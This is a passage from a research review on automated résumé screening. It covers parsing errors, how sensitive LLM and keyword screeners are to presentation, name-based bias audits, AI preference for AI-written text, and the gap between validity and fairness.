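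### Other ways errors could become unequal

Résumés differ between groups in other ways besides names. Most of these other differences could plausibly lead to more parsing errors for some groups, but no study has measured a difference in error rates.

| Feature of the résumé | What could go wrong | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Two surnames, or only one name | The parser files "García" in "Ana García López" as a middle name, or leaves a required surname field empty | Conjectured |
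| National CV format | A grid of personal details confuses the reading order, or the parser swaps day and month | Conjectured |
| Foreign degree or employer | The taxonomy has no matching entry, so the software picks the wrong level or none | Conjectured |
| Language other than English | The model understands the text less well | Measured for answering questions, not for filling fields |
| Two languages in one résumé | The parser applies one language's headings and date rules to both | Conjectured |
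| Feminine form of a job title | Matching software links it to different jobs | Measured, after extraction |
| Career breaks, overlapping jobs or many short jobs | The parser merges jobs or attaches dates to the wrong one | Conjectured |
| File made on a phone or with assistive technology | The file is a photograph, or stores its text in an unusual order | Conjectured |

The evidence on language comes from *JobResQA* (Carrino, Estrella and colleagues, 2026), a set of 581 questions a recruiter might ask about 105 pairs of synthetic résumés and job descriptions, all translated from English into four other languages. Several families of open-weight language models answered well in English and Spanish but substantially worse in Italian, German and Chinese. The content was the same in each language, so the difference came from either the language or the translation quality. Only about a quarter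 of the questions were basic, and placeholders replaced names, employers and schools, so the results can't show how often a parser would misread those fields.

Job titles can disadvantage women even when the parser makes no errors. In Spanish, the word for a lawyer is *abogada* for a woman and *abogado* for a man. García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages*, gave five text-matching models both forms of the same titles in four languages and compared the ranked lists of jobs each form returned. On their scale, 1 means identical lists and 0.5 means one list is the reverse of the other. When the jobs in the list had masculine titles, scores ran from 0.89 to 0.95. In the worst Spanish case for one model, eight of the top 20 results for *abogada* contained words such as "assistant" or "intern", compared with two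 for *abogado*.

Developers can largely remove this effect. In the competition described in *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2025* (2025), the best systems averaged above 0.97 in Spanish and German, and one team translated every title into English first. Gasco and colleagues caution in *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026* (2026) that stable rankings under such changes do not comprehensively demonstrate fairness. Where the effect remains, a correction step won't help, because the applicant meant to write *abogada*.

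Known weaknesses of parsers give some support to the conjectured ways that errors could fall more on some groups. Lever's parser cannot read image files, so it would not be able to read a photograph of a paper résumé. Johary and colleagues used a rule that deleted jobs longer than 40 years, which could affect only older people. Such weaknesses create a gap between groups only if the relevant feature is more common in one group's résumés, and it isn't always obvious which group would be worse off. An applicant writing on a phone may send a plain page that parses well, while a parser may miss half the job history of a graduate who uses a designer's two-column template.

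### Which errors do the most harm

The applicant's name is the best-studied résumé field, but probably one of the least important for filtering. In the test by Kurowski and colleagues, the parser extracted contact details for the applicants whose names it missed, so a recruiter could still have reached them. A misread name can create a duplicate record, or stop an employer from matching the applicant to an earlier application or a background check. But it does not lower a score calculated from experience and qualifications, whereas a wrong date or degree can.

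A parser can have the same overall error rate for two groups and still cause more wrongful rejections in one of them. Suppose it makes 50 errors per 1,000 résumés in each group. In the first group, 40 errors are in names and 10 in dates, and in the second, 10 are in names and 40 in dates. If three in ten date errors push a qualified applicant below the employer's minimum, and name errors never do, the filter wrongly rejects 3 people per 1,000 in the first group and 12 per 1,000 in the second.

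The harm from a parsing error also depends on the job. Failing to record an applicant's driving licence makes no difference to most office applications but can end an application to be a bus driver.

### An audit that would settle the question

Researchers could use matched résumés to measure how much the parser itself contributes to differences in error rates between groups. They would write the correct record first and generate the résumé from it, so that the answer key contained no parsing mistakes. They would then make copies that differ in one feature, such as the name, the number of surnames, the country of the degree or a career break, and save each copy in several layouts and file types.

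Xiao and colleagues placed sets of names into realistic templates, and their design would need few changes to test résumé parsers. *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (2025) offers 1,730 artificial CVs, modelled on donated real ones, that could serve as starting material.

For each field and group, the researchers would report how often the parser omitted the value, got it wrong, invented it or attached it to the wrong job. If the parser missed a job, they would have to count every field of that job as an error, which Zhu and colleagues did not do in their accuracy figures. The researchers would also need far more than the 100 real résumés in that test. A simple comparison would need about 1,900 résumés per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 4% and 6% in a single field. Matching can reduce that number, but copies of a few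 templates add less information than the same number of independent résumés, because the parser may make the same mistake on every copy.

Testing many fields also produces false alarms. With 19 fields and four group comparisons for each, about four of the 76 tests would appear significant at the usual 5% threshold by chance, even if the parser were equally accurate for every group. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes an audit that uses paired résumés and a standard correction for this problem to test ranking software. The same statistics would work for parsed fields.

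Matched résumés hold layout, language and career history constant, so they can't show whether real applicants from one group get more parsing errors because their résumés differ in those ways. Researchers would need real résumés from people who state their own group, and annotators who label the fields without seeing the parser's output. With a large enough sample, they could compare applicants who used similar layouts and see how much of any gap remained. Such data is hard to get. Quer and colleagues limited their analysis to gender and age because, in their reading of EU data protection law, a company can't store other sensitive attributes.

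In both parts, the researchers would run the correct record and the parsed record through the same employer's filter and count the qualified applicants who pass only with the correct one. If they also kept the record each real applicant submitted after the correction step, they could measure the remaining errors by group and see whether correction had narrowed or widened the gap between groups.

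## Experiments that change a résumé's presentation but not its content

No published study appears to have run the same applicants through a screening tool with both a correct record and a parsed one. The closest experiments hold an applicant's qualifications fixed, change how the résumé presents them, and check whether the screening result changes. It often does with small language models. Larger models handle rewording much better, but researchers have not tested them on the scrambled text that a bad parser produces.

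### Five versions of the same candidates

The most direct test comes from Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*. They chose 17 occupations from O\*NET, a US government database of jobs and the skills they require, and created six fictional candidates for each: two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified. They then turned each of the 102 profiles into five résumés:

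- an original with bullet points
- a wordier version that repeats the same facts
- a version in paragraphs
- a version with the smooth tone of AI writing
- a version with simulated layout damage, including extraction errors and text out of order.

A program removed any version that had lost a required fact, gained a skill or revealed the candidate's level, and 505 of the 510 versions remained. The layout damage was therefore fairly mild, because a real parser can omit an entire job from a résumé, and this check would have excluded a version with that error.

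Chen and Xiao had a language model score each résumé separately against the requirements of the occupation, then compared the scores of two candidates for the same job. Separate scoring avoids a problem reported in *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), where swapping the order of two résumés shown side by side significantly altered which one language models chose.

The second column below gives the share of pairs in which the better candidate got the higher score. The third gives the share of 1,000 matched comparisons in which a new presentation produced a different result from the original résumés.

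| Screening system | Better candidate scored higher | Decision changed with presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.1% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.1% | 28.5% |
| BM25 (keywords) | 48.8% | 4.0% |
| TF-IDF (keywords) | 47.6% | 5.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model from Meta, was the best at ordering candidates, but changes in presentation still altered almost 30% of its decisions. Part of the instability depends on the prompt format. When Chen and Xiao switched this model from a plain prompt to the chat format it was trained on, the share of decisions that changed fell from 35.7% to 29.6%. The same switch made Gemma better at ordering candidates but less stable.

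Chen and Xiao break the results down by type of presentation for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Layout damage changed 47.2% of its decisions, AI polish 40.4%, paragraphs 38.0% and extra words 25.2%. Layout damage is the closest of the four to a parsing error, but the model put the better candidate ahead only slightly more than half the time. Chen and Xiao treat the breakdown as an illustration and do not claim that other models would show the same order.

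### What a changed decision means

A changed decision can correct a mistake. Suppose a model gives the better of two payroll candidates 70 and the weaker one 75, but gives them 74 and 72 when their résumés are written as paragraphs, so that it now ranks them correctly. Only one ranking of a pair can be right, so a change shows that the model was wrong at least once, but not which version caused the error.

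Ties also raise the count of changed results, because a comparison can put either candidate ahead or leave them tied. If two scores of 75 become 75 and 74, that counts as a change, just as a complete reversal does. About a fifth of the pairs consist of two candidates at the same level, where a one-point change in one score is enough to break a tie.

Some decisions might have changed even if the presentation had stayed the same, because language models can give different answers to the same prompt, depending on a setting called temperature. Chen and Xiao do not report the temperature or what happened when a model scored an unchanged résumé again, so readers cannot separate the effect of presentation from random variation.

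However, Chen and Xiao changed both résumés in a pair in the same way, which could hide harm. If layout damage took five points off every candidate, no decision would change and the test would show no effect. In real hiring, a résumé with damaged text is compared mostly with clean ones, since only about 20% of the résumés that Zhu and colleagues examined had complex layouts. Losing the same five points could then keep the applicant from getting an interview.

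The changed-decision rate therefore measures instability in small, old models. It can't be used to calculate how many people an employer would reject because of a parser's layout errors.

### Why keyword filters look stable in one test and fail in another

BM25 and TF-IDF are older methods that score a document by the query words it contains, with more weight for rare words. In Chen and Xiao's test they were far more stable than any language model, because the new versions the researchers wrote of each résumé kept most of the phrases from the job requirements, so the keyword scores barely changed. The two methods put the better candidate ahead in fewer than half of the pairs, partly because a tie counted as a failure.

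*Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (Fofanah, 2026) reports the opposite result from a simulation using 1,000 artificial pairs of résumés and jobs. The simulation varies the résumés' wording by swapping synonyms, expanding acronyms, changing job titles and reordering descriptions. One simulated screening tool requires a minimum number of matching keywords. The other uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and passes résumés whose embeddings are close enough to the job description's.

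The keyword filter wrongly rejected 55% of qualified candidates and the embedding method 8%. Fofanah calls this rate of wrongful rejection "algorithmic friction". But the simulation removes or replaces the words that the keyword filter matches, so the filter was bound to do badly. The two experiments are compatible because a keyword filter is stable as long as the keywords stay in the résumé and fails once they are lost.

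Fofanah's comparison also has an arithmetical problem. The two tools were supposed to pass similar numbers of people, but the reported precision and recall imply otherwise:

| For every 100 qualified candidates | Keyword filter | Embedding method |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified candidates passed | 45 | 92 |
| Unqualified candidates passed | 28 | 11 |
| Total passed | 73 | 103 |

The embedding method passed about 42% more people, which by itself would reduce wrongful rejections. It still did better on both kinds of error, but Fofanah doesn't name the embedding model, and the keyword filter is a simplified version that no vendor sells. The 55% figure comes from the simulation's settings and is weak evidence of how many qualified people real applicant tracking systems reject.

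Fofanah gives the example of a candidate who writes "statistical analysis" where the job description has "data modeling". A correction step would do little about this type of rejection, as with Indeed's "time management" search.

### Rankings that depend on line breaks

Embeddings also have weaknesses. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four commercial embedding models that can rank résumés by their similarity to a job advertisement. They used 525 synthetic résumés, 1,175 from a public collection and 154 job advertisements. In one experiment they replaced every line break in a résumé with a space, as text extraction can easily do, and left the words and their order unchanged.

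With Mistral's embedding model, 73% of the synthetic résumés in the top five dropped out when their line breaks were removed. The average across all four models and three list lengths (top 5, 10 and 100) was 28% for the synthetic résumés and 15% for those from the public collection. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that the synthetic résumés were affected more because their formatting was more structured. Adding ten typing errors per résumé also moved candidates out of the top group, though with most models less often than removing line breaks did.

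Seshadri and colleagues rank each altered résumé against the original scores of the others. This is closer to the situation of one applicant with a badly extracted file than Chen and Xiao's design is. It is also a harsh measure, because a fall from fifth place to sixth counts as exclusion. The synthetic résumés also came largely from technical fields and resembled one another, and when many candidates have almost the same score, a tiny change can move one of them several places.

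Replacing an applicant's name with another typical of the same race and gender moved résumés about as much as replacing it with one typical of a different group. Tests of these models for demographic bias therefore also need to measure their general instability.

### An early audit of two personality-scoring tools

Only one of these experiments tested complete commercial products. *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) examined Crystal and Humantic AI, which predict a job seeker's personality from a résumé or a LinkedIn profile. The team bought subscriptions to both tools and tested them from November 2020 to September 2021 with résumés from 89 volunteers. Both tools produced scores for DiSC, a four-trait personality model whose own website advises against using it to screen applicants.

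The researchers gave each tool two inputs for the same people and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means that the tool ranked everyone in the same order both times. The researchers took 0.90 as the minimum for decisions about individuals and 0.95 as the desirable standard.

| Tool | Inputs compared | Correlation, by trait |
|---|---|---|
| Crystal | Résumé as PDF and as raw text | 0.82 to 0.92 |
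| Crystal | PDF résumé and LinkedIn profile | 0.23 to 0.53 |
| Humantic AI | Résumé as PDF and as Word file (DOCX) | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Humantic AI | Résumé with and without a LinkedIn address | 0.08 to 0.69 |

Crystal gave identical scores when it received the same raw text twice, even a month apart, so randomness is unlikely to explain the difference between file types. Chen and Xiao's experiment didn't include this check. However, the PDF tests took place four months before the text tests, so an update to Crystal could explain the difference. Humantic AI's better result doesn't prove that it extracted text more reliably, because the researchers never gave it raw text. It may have made the same mistakes with both file types.

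Adding a LinkedIn address had a much larger effect on Humantic AI because the tool stored it with the résumé's email address. After that, the tool returned the same personality score for any document with that email address. When the researchers uploaded PDFs that were blank except for an email address, the tool produced profiles with a name, photograph and work history from LinkedIn.

One volunteer's résumé included contact details for referees, and Humantic AI wrongly stored a link between a referee's email address and the volunteer's LinkedIn profile. If the referee had later applied for a job through the same tool, the employer could have seen a personality score based on the volunteer's career.

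Correcting the résumé could not fix this, because the tool would still use the referee's email address to find the wrong LinkedIn profile, even if the résumé was accurate and a parser extracted every field correctly. The researchers shifted a linked profile's score by submitting a résumé with the words "sneaky" and "adversarial", but this did not break the link. The tool's opt-out form also appeared not to work. A new email address might have avoided the problem, but the referee would first have had to know that the link existed.

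Rhea and colleagues did not measure hiring outcomes, and their results describe the products as they were in 2020 and 2021. The audit is still useful evidence of a type of error that a correction step can't fix, because the wrong data never appears among the parsed fields.

### Preference for AI-written text

An applicant can also change a résumé's presentation by having a language model rewrite it. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. They had several models write a new summary for the top of each one, based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one, seeing only those two texts.

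After adjusting for features of the writing such as length and tone, Xu and colleagues found that the larger models were 67 to 82 percentage points more likely to choose their own summary than the human one. A gap of 82 points means that the model chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%.

They also simulated filling a four-place shortlist from ten candidates, five with human-written summaries and the same five with AI-written ones. Candidates with AI summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to get a place, depending on the occupation. When models chose between two AI summaries, they favoured their own much less consistently, and GPT-4o tended to choose DeepSeek-V3's over its own. Much of the effect may therefore be a preference for AI-style prose in general.

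Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced GPT-4o's gap from 82 to 61 points and Llama 3.3-70B's from 79 to 30. Letting two very small models vote alongside the main one reduced GPT-4o's gap to 30. However, replacing the small models with two coin tosses would still have halved the gap, so the vote may work largely by making the choice more random, which would also make it worse at recognising good candidates.

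In practice, a screening tool usually receives more than a summary. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested evaluators that also see the CV. They had 11 models write cover letters for 500 pairings of candidates and jobs, and nine models score the applications from 1 to 10. Most of the evaluators, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, were newer than those Xu and colleagues used.

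When the evaluators saw only the letter, the most favoured writer, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gained an average of 0.45 points. When they could also see the CV, the largest average advantage was 0.12 points. By comparison, the stronger and weaker groups of candidates were 2.25 points apart on their CVs alone.

A small average effect can still matter near a cut-off. Pagan and colleagues ranked the 50 candidates for each job on their CVs, then added cover letters. When the same model wrote every letter, this displaced 7.6% to 9.5% of the top 25, or about two people. They also tested giving the top 25 a different model from the bottom 25. In the worst combination, the top candidates used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that people can run free on a laptop, and the others used DeepSeek V3.2. This pushed 1.8 more people out of the top 25, roughly doubling the disruption.

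This bias affects tools that evaluate an applicant's prose. A filter that uses only dates and degrees would avoid it, but errors in those fields could still affect its results.

### Larger and newer models

Chen and Xiao's largest model had about eight billion parameters, but employers can use far stronger models. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested several of these on pairs of résumés with the same qualifications worded differently. The table shows how often each model correctly declined to choose between them.

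| Model | Software jobs | Nurse practitioner jobs | Software jobs, real résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18% | 23% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% | 94% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 84% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |

Llama-3.1-8B, the best of Chen and Xiao's language models, did poorly in Castleman and colleagues' test, which suggests that model size explains much of the instability Chen and Xiao found. The two studies are only loosely comparable, because Castleman and colleagues showed the model both résumés side by side and allowed it to abstain. The copies also carried different signals of race and gender, so a wrong choice might reflect those signals rather than the wording.

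A model could also do well on this test by abstaining too often. Llama-3.3-70B treated 96% of the equal pairs for software jobs as equal, but it also abstained on 26% of the pairs where one candidate was better. GPT-5 abstained on only 4% of those pairs, so abstaining too often doesn't explain its result.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the rewording kept the text in order. No published test appears to have given the leading models of late 2026 both a clean and a badly extracted version of the same résumé. Those models would probably handle a few misplaced lines well, given how well the 2025 models handled new wording. But if extraction puts sidebar text in the middle of a work history, the result may no longer show which date belongs to which job, and even a very capable model would have to guess.

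Parsing can also help a model judge a résumé. *AI Hiring with LLMs* (2025) describes a screening system that extracts structured information from a résumé before a language model scores it. Adding this step brought the model's scores closer to those of human recruiters, but the result doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain if the extracted fields contained errors.

Missing information is a separate problem, and a better model may make its effects more predictable. When two résumés differed by a single relevant qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better one in 87% to 93% of cases and GPT-5 in 83% to 90%. If a parser loses one applicant's certificate but keeps an equally qualified rival's, a model that is given only the parsed records will usually choose the rival, which is the correct decision based on those records.

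## Experiments that change only the applicant's apparent group

In a matched-résumé experiment, researchers give a screening tool copies of the same résumé that differ only in a sign of the applicant's group, usually the name. The tool normally receives clean, complete text, so parsing errors can't explain a difference in its decisions. Recent language models mostly show small gaps in these tests, and the gaps more often favour women and Black applicants than men and White applicants. The main exception is pay, where models still tend to suggest higher salaries for men.

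### How a matched pair works

Economists developed the method to study human employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Those with typically White names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied a later version of the design to 14 language models. They created 24,024 pairs of profiles for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings in the US. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and different names. For each profile, the model answered yes or no to whether the employer should invite the applicant to a phone interview. This is how the pairs divided for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023:

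| Answers | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer for both names | 22,628 |
| Yes for the White name only | 953 |
| Yes for the Black name only | 443 |

The gap is the difference between the last two rows divided by the total number of pairs: (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. How much this matters depends on how many applicants pass. If 10% of one group and 8% of the other get an interview, the impact ratio is 0.80, exactly the four-fifths threshold. If the rates are 80% and 78%, the gap is the same but the ratio is 0.975.

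Only the name differs within a pair, so a consistent gap must come from the names. It need not come from race alone, because a name also suggests education, income and citizenship, as *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) points out. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) varies names across eight combinations of race and gender, and uses these labels to describe what a name signals, not anyone's actual group.

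The design leaves out everything that happens before the model receives the record. Gao and colleagues supplied each profile as structured data with every field already correct, so they could not detect a parser that loses one applicant's second surname or another's first job. The design also doesn't cover differences between real groups of applicants, such as how often they have career breaks, because it deliberately makes the two records otherwise the same.

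### A 2024 result, restated as a risk

In the best-known experiment on ranking résumés, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models on nine occupations, adding names typical of Black and White men and women to anonymous résumés. According to *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026), they used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions.

White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. White men's names had an advantage over Black men's names in all 27 combinations of model and occupation. The gender results were less one-sided, with men's names ahead in 51.9% of tests and women's in 11.1%.

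The 85.1% is a share of statistical tests, although people often quote it as a measure of how much Black applicants lose. A test that pools thousands of rankings can detect even a very small advantage. In one case where the paper reports its size, White names had an advantage of about 10% among the top tenth of candidates for accounting jobs.

In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the data to estimate how often a serious gap occurs. For one of the three models, GritLM, they took the top 50 candidates in each ranking and calculated the impact ratio between White and Black men. The ratio averaged 0.763 but ranged from 0.042 to 1. It fell below 0.80 in 55% of rankings and below 0.666 in only 21%. The researchers based the 0.666 threshold on statistical significance.

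The formula always divides the lower selection rate by the higher one, so a ranking that strongly favoured Black men would also count as harmful. The 55% is therefore the chance of a large gap in either direction. Its confidence interval is narrow (54% to 57%) because the dataset is very large, but the interval doesn't account for the possibility that the simulation might not resemble real hiring well. Wilson, Kang and colleagues rate the underlying knowledge as weak.

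The design also makes large gaps between groups likely. The candidates in each set were equally qualified, so even a tiny effect of the name could decide their order. In a real applicant pool, differences in experience would separate most candidates, and the name would matter mainly among those who were nearly tied.

### Most newer models lean the other way

GPT-3.5 was the only model in Gao and colleagues' test that significantly favoured White names, and the only one that significantly favoured men. Among the 13 models released since, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. These are the gaps for some of them, in percentage points:

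| Model | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | White names, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | Women, 5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black names, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Black names, 0.37 | No clear gap |
| Gemma 4 31B | Black names, 0.67 | Women, 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

The smallest gaps in the table, 0.37 and 0.18 points, would no longer be significant after a correction for testing so many models.

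Llama-3.1-8B had the largest racial gap of the newer models, 3.01 points in favour of Black names. It also gave different answers to the two applicants in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. These figures imply that about 2,180 of those pairs favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White one. Changing the name can therefore change many more decisions than the net gap shows. Many of those changes probably have little to do with race, since Seshadri and colleagues found that swapping one name for another typical of the same group moved résumés about as much as changing the group.

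Castleman and colleagues found gaps in a similar direction with a different task. They asked nine models to choose between equally qualified candidates. In one version the models could decline to choose, and in another they had to pick someone. When required to pick, an unbiased model would choose each group half the time. Several models chose White men least often, and software jobs were among the clearest cases. GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. For a sales job that required German, the gaps shrank or reversed.

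### Studies that disagree

Earlier and later experiments used other tasks and had mixed results. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) had models rate synthetic candidates. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models whether to hire a candidate and what to pay. Keita and colleagues had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 public résumés, each in 12 versions covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups.

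| Study | Task | Who had the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* | Rate a candidate | Women, moderately; Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates, moderately in most models |
| Gao and colleagues | Say yes or no to an interview | In models since 2024, Black names and women, or neither group |
| Castleman and colleagues | Choose one of two equal candidates | Black candidates and women in several models; almost no gap for GPT-5 |
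| *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* | Decide whether to hire | Women, whom models were up to three times as likely to hire |
| The same study | Recommend pay | Men; women got about 89 cents to the dollar from some models |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Men, by 1.0% to 2.8%; race gaps varied by model |

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, describes two more experiments in which models mostly favoured women. In David Rozado's experiment, nearly all of 22 models favoured women across 70 professions. In JobFair, seven of ten models showed a significant bias against men in at least one industry.

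Two results fit this pattern less well. In 2023, Veldanda and colleagues found no detectable bias by race or gender, but Gao and colleagues object that the candidates in that experiment also differed in education, experience and skills, which makes the effect of a name hard to isolate. In a 2025 experiment by An and colleagues, which Keita and colleagues cite, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. An audit that reports race and gender separately may miss a group that does badly, because averaging over both sexes could hide the low scores of Black men.

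### What could explain the differences

**Model generation.** Gao and colleagues suggest that training models to behave acceptably first overcorrected the biases they had learned from their original text, then brought them closer to neutral. Their OpenAI results fit this account. GPT-3.5 favoured White names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini favoured neither. But they didn't test the effect of this training, and only one model represents the early end of the trend. Size may also matter, since Llama-3.3-70B showed no clear racial gap, while a smaller Llama model had the largest gap of any newer model.

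The panel ends in April 2026 and includes many small, cheap models. None of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether those models' gaps are closer to GPT-5.4-mini's or to Llama's.

A model can favour women when choosing whom to hire but favour men when setting pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* found both in the same research, so differences between models can't fully explain the conflicting results. An audit that counts only interview invitations would show an advantage for women and miss their lower pay.

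Part of the salary gap in Keita and colleagues' experiment comes from wording. Their male versions described a "technical" professional, for example, and their female versions an "understanding" one. To separate the effect of wording from that of name, title and pronouns, they altered 300 résumés so that some combined a man's name, title and pronouns with the feminine wording and others did the reverse. Masculine wording raised the salary estimates of all four models in this part of the experiment. A man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimates of three models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but of only one when it described a senior expert with fairness training. Where name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, it made up roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

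An instruction to avoid bias can work in a simple test but fail in a realistic one. When Karvonen and Marks (2025) added realistic hiring context to prompts with such instructions, the instructions stopped working, and interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, with higher rates for Black and female candidates. For job context, Gao and colleagues gave models only the employer's name, job title, location and posting date, so the gaps of zero to three points they found by race may not carry over to a system that reads full job descriptions and company policies.

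The wording of a job advertisement may matter too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models play job seekers and rate their interest in a job on a ten-point scale. When the advertisement used coded language that suggested exclusion, Black personas gave the lowest scores, about 6.8 for both sexes. Within each racial group, men and women differed by no more than 0.16 points. The experiment measured an advertisement's appeal, which affects who applies, and is weaker evidence of how a model would judge applicants.

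Gao and colleagues' models judged applicants one at a time and could accept all of them. A ranking has only so many places at the top, so a negligible difference in scores can change an applicant's outcome. The forced choices in Castleman and colleagues' study can do the same. Claude Sonnet 4 usually recognised equal candidates as equal when it could decline to choose, but selected groups at unequal rates when it had to pick one. An employer who wants a shortlist of ten will often force that choice.

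The way researchers signal an applicant's group can affect the result. Castleman and colleagues tested names and more explicit signs, such as an award from an association for professionals of a particular race or gender. With the explicit signs, models were more likely to make an unjustified choice between equal candidates. The models wrongly preferred White men in 14% of comparisons and the other groups in 24% on average.

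A White equivalent of such an award is hard to construct because few real associations say they are for White professionals, and a model might mark a candidate down for belonging to one. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, therefore gave White candidates memberships with no stated race. Keita and colleagues used a university alumni network, but when they checked, four models identified the candidate as White in only 8% of answers. The models correctly identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates in at least 98.5%. Comparing White applicants with others can therefore partly mean comparing résumés that show no obvious group with résumés that clearly show one.

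### Neutral because it cannot judge

A tool that chose applicants by coin toss would pass any of these tests, yet it would reject half the qualified applicants. Suppose two groups each have 100 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants. From each group, the tool randomly selects 50 qualified and 50 unqualified applicants. The impact ratio is 1.0, but the tool has wrongly rejected 50 qualified people in each group.

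In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) audited eight widely used AI platforms in two experiments. The first compared matched fictitious résumés and found biases that depended on the job and on combinations of race and gender. The second tested competence by pairing résumés with unrelated jobs and by manipulating keywords. Several models that looked relatively unbiased in the first experiment could not tell relevant from irrelevant experience in the second, which Webster calls the "illusion of neutrality".

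This failure differs from the instability that Rhea and colleagues found in personality-scoring tools. A tool that gives every applicant 7 out of 10 is stable and treats all groups alike, but its scores contain no information about who can do the job.

Castleman and colleagues measure the two properties separately. Criterion validity is the share of unequal pairs in which a model picks the better candidate. Discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs in which it abstains from choosing. Both measures are necessary, as the results for Llama-3.3-70B show. The model treated nearly all equal pairs as equal, but it also abstained on many unequal ones. When one candidate had a single extra qualification, it picked that candidate only 44% to 50% of the time. Abstentions made up 94% of all its errors on unequal pairs.

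A model that abstains from choosing between two candidates does less harm than one that chooses the weaker candidate, provided that someone then looks at both. Castleman and colleagues argue that models should lean towards abstaining for this reason. If the software instead treats "no preference" as a tie and sorts tied applicants by application date, the better candidate can still rank below the weaker one.

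High validity doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in an average of 96% of pairs, the highest in the test, but it was also one of the models that selected groups at unequal rates when forced to choose one candidate.

### Age, disability and national origin

Most of this research covers race and gender. Gao and colleagues kept age the same within each pair, Keita and colleagues gave all 12 versions of a résumé the same age band, and Castleman and colleagues varied only race and gender, so none of these studies can show whether a model treats a 58-year-old payroll supervisor differently from a 35-year-old one. The omission matters because field experiments have found that human employers discriminate against older and disabled candidates at least as severely as against ethnic minorities, according to a 2023 analysis by Lippens and colleagues that Keita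 and colleagues cite.

An age experiment would also be harder to design. A researcher can change the name on a résumé without changing the work history, but 30 years of jobs reveal an applicant's age. Removing some of those jobs would change the applicant's qualifications as well.

Glazko and colleagues (2024) added disability-related awards to a résumé, and GPT-4 ranked it below the same résumé without them. An extra award should help a candidate or make no difference, so the lower rank is hard to justify. A version of GPT-4 customised with diversity principles showed less of this bias. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the result may not hold for its successors.

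There is less evidence on national origin, and it is harder to interpret. Keita and colleagues included Arab applicants, whom most such studies leave out, and found that men's salary estimates exceeded women's in that group as in the other five. But their Arab, Asian and Hispanic versions also listed a language, and an employer may reasonably value a second language. If the model's results differed between those versions and the White ones, the cause would be unclear, since it could be either the applicant's origin or the language skill.

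### When a person makes the final decision

Employers often keep a recruiter in the process to catch the software's bad recommendations. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Kyra Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review. Whether human review protects applicants depends on how often reviewers overrule the software.

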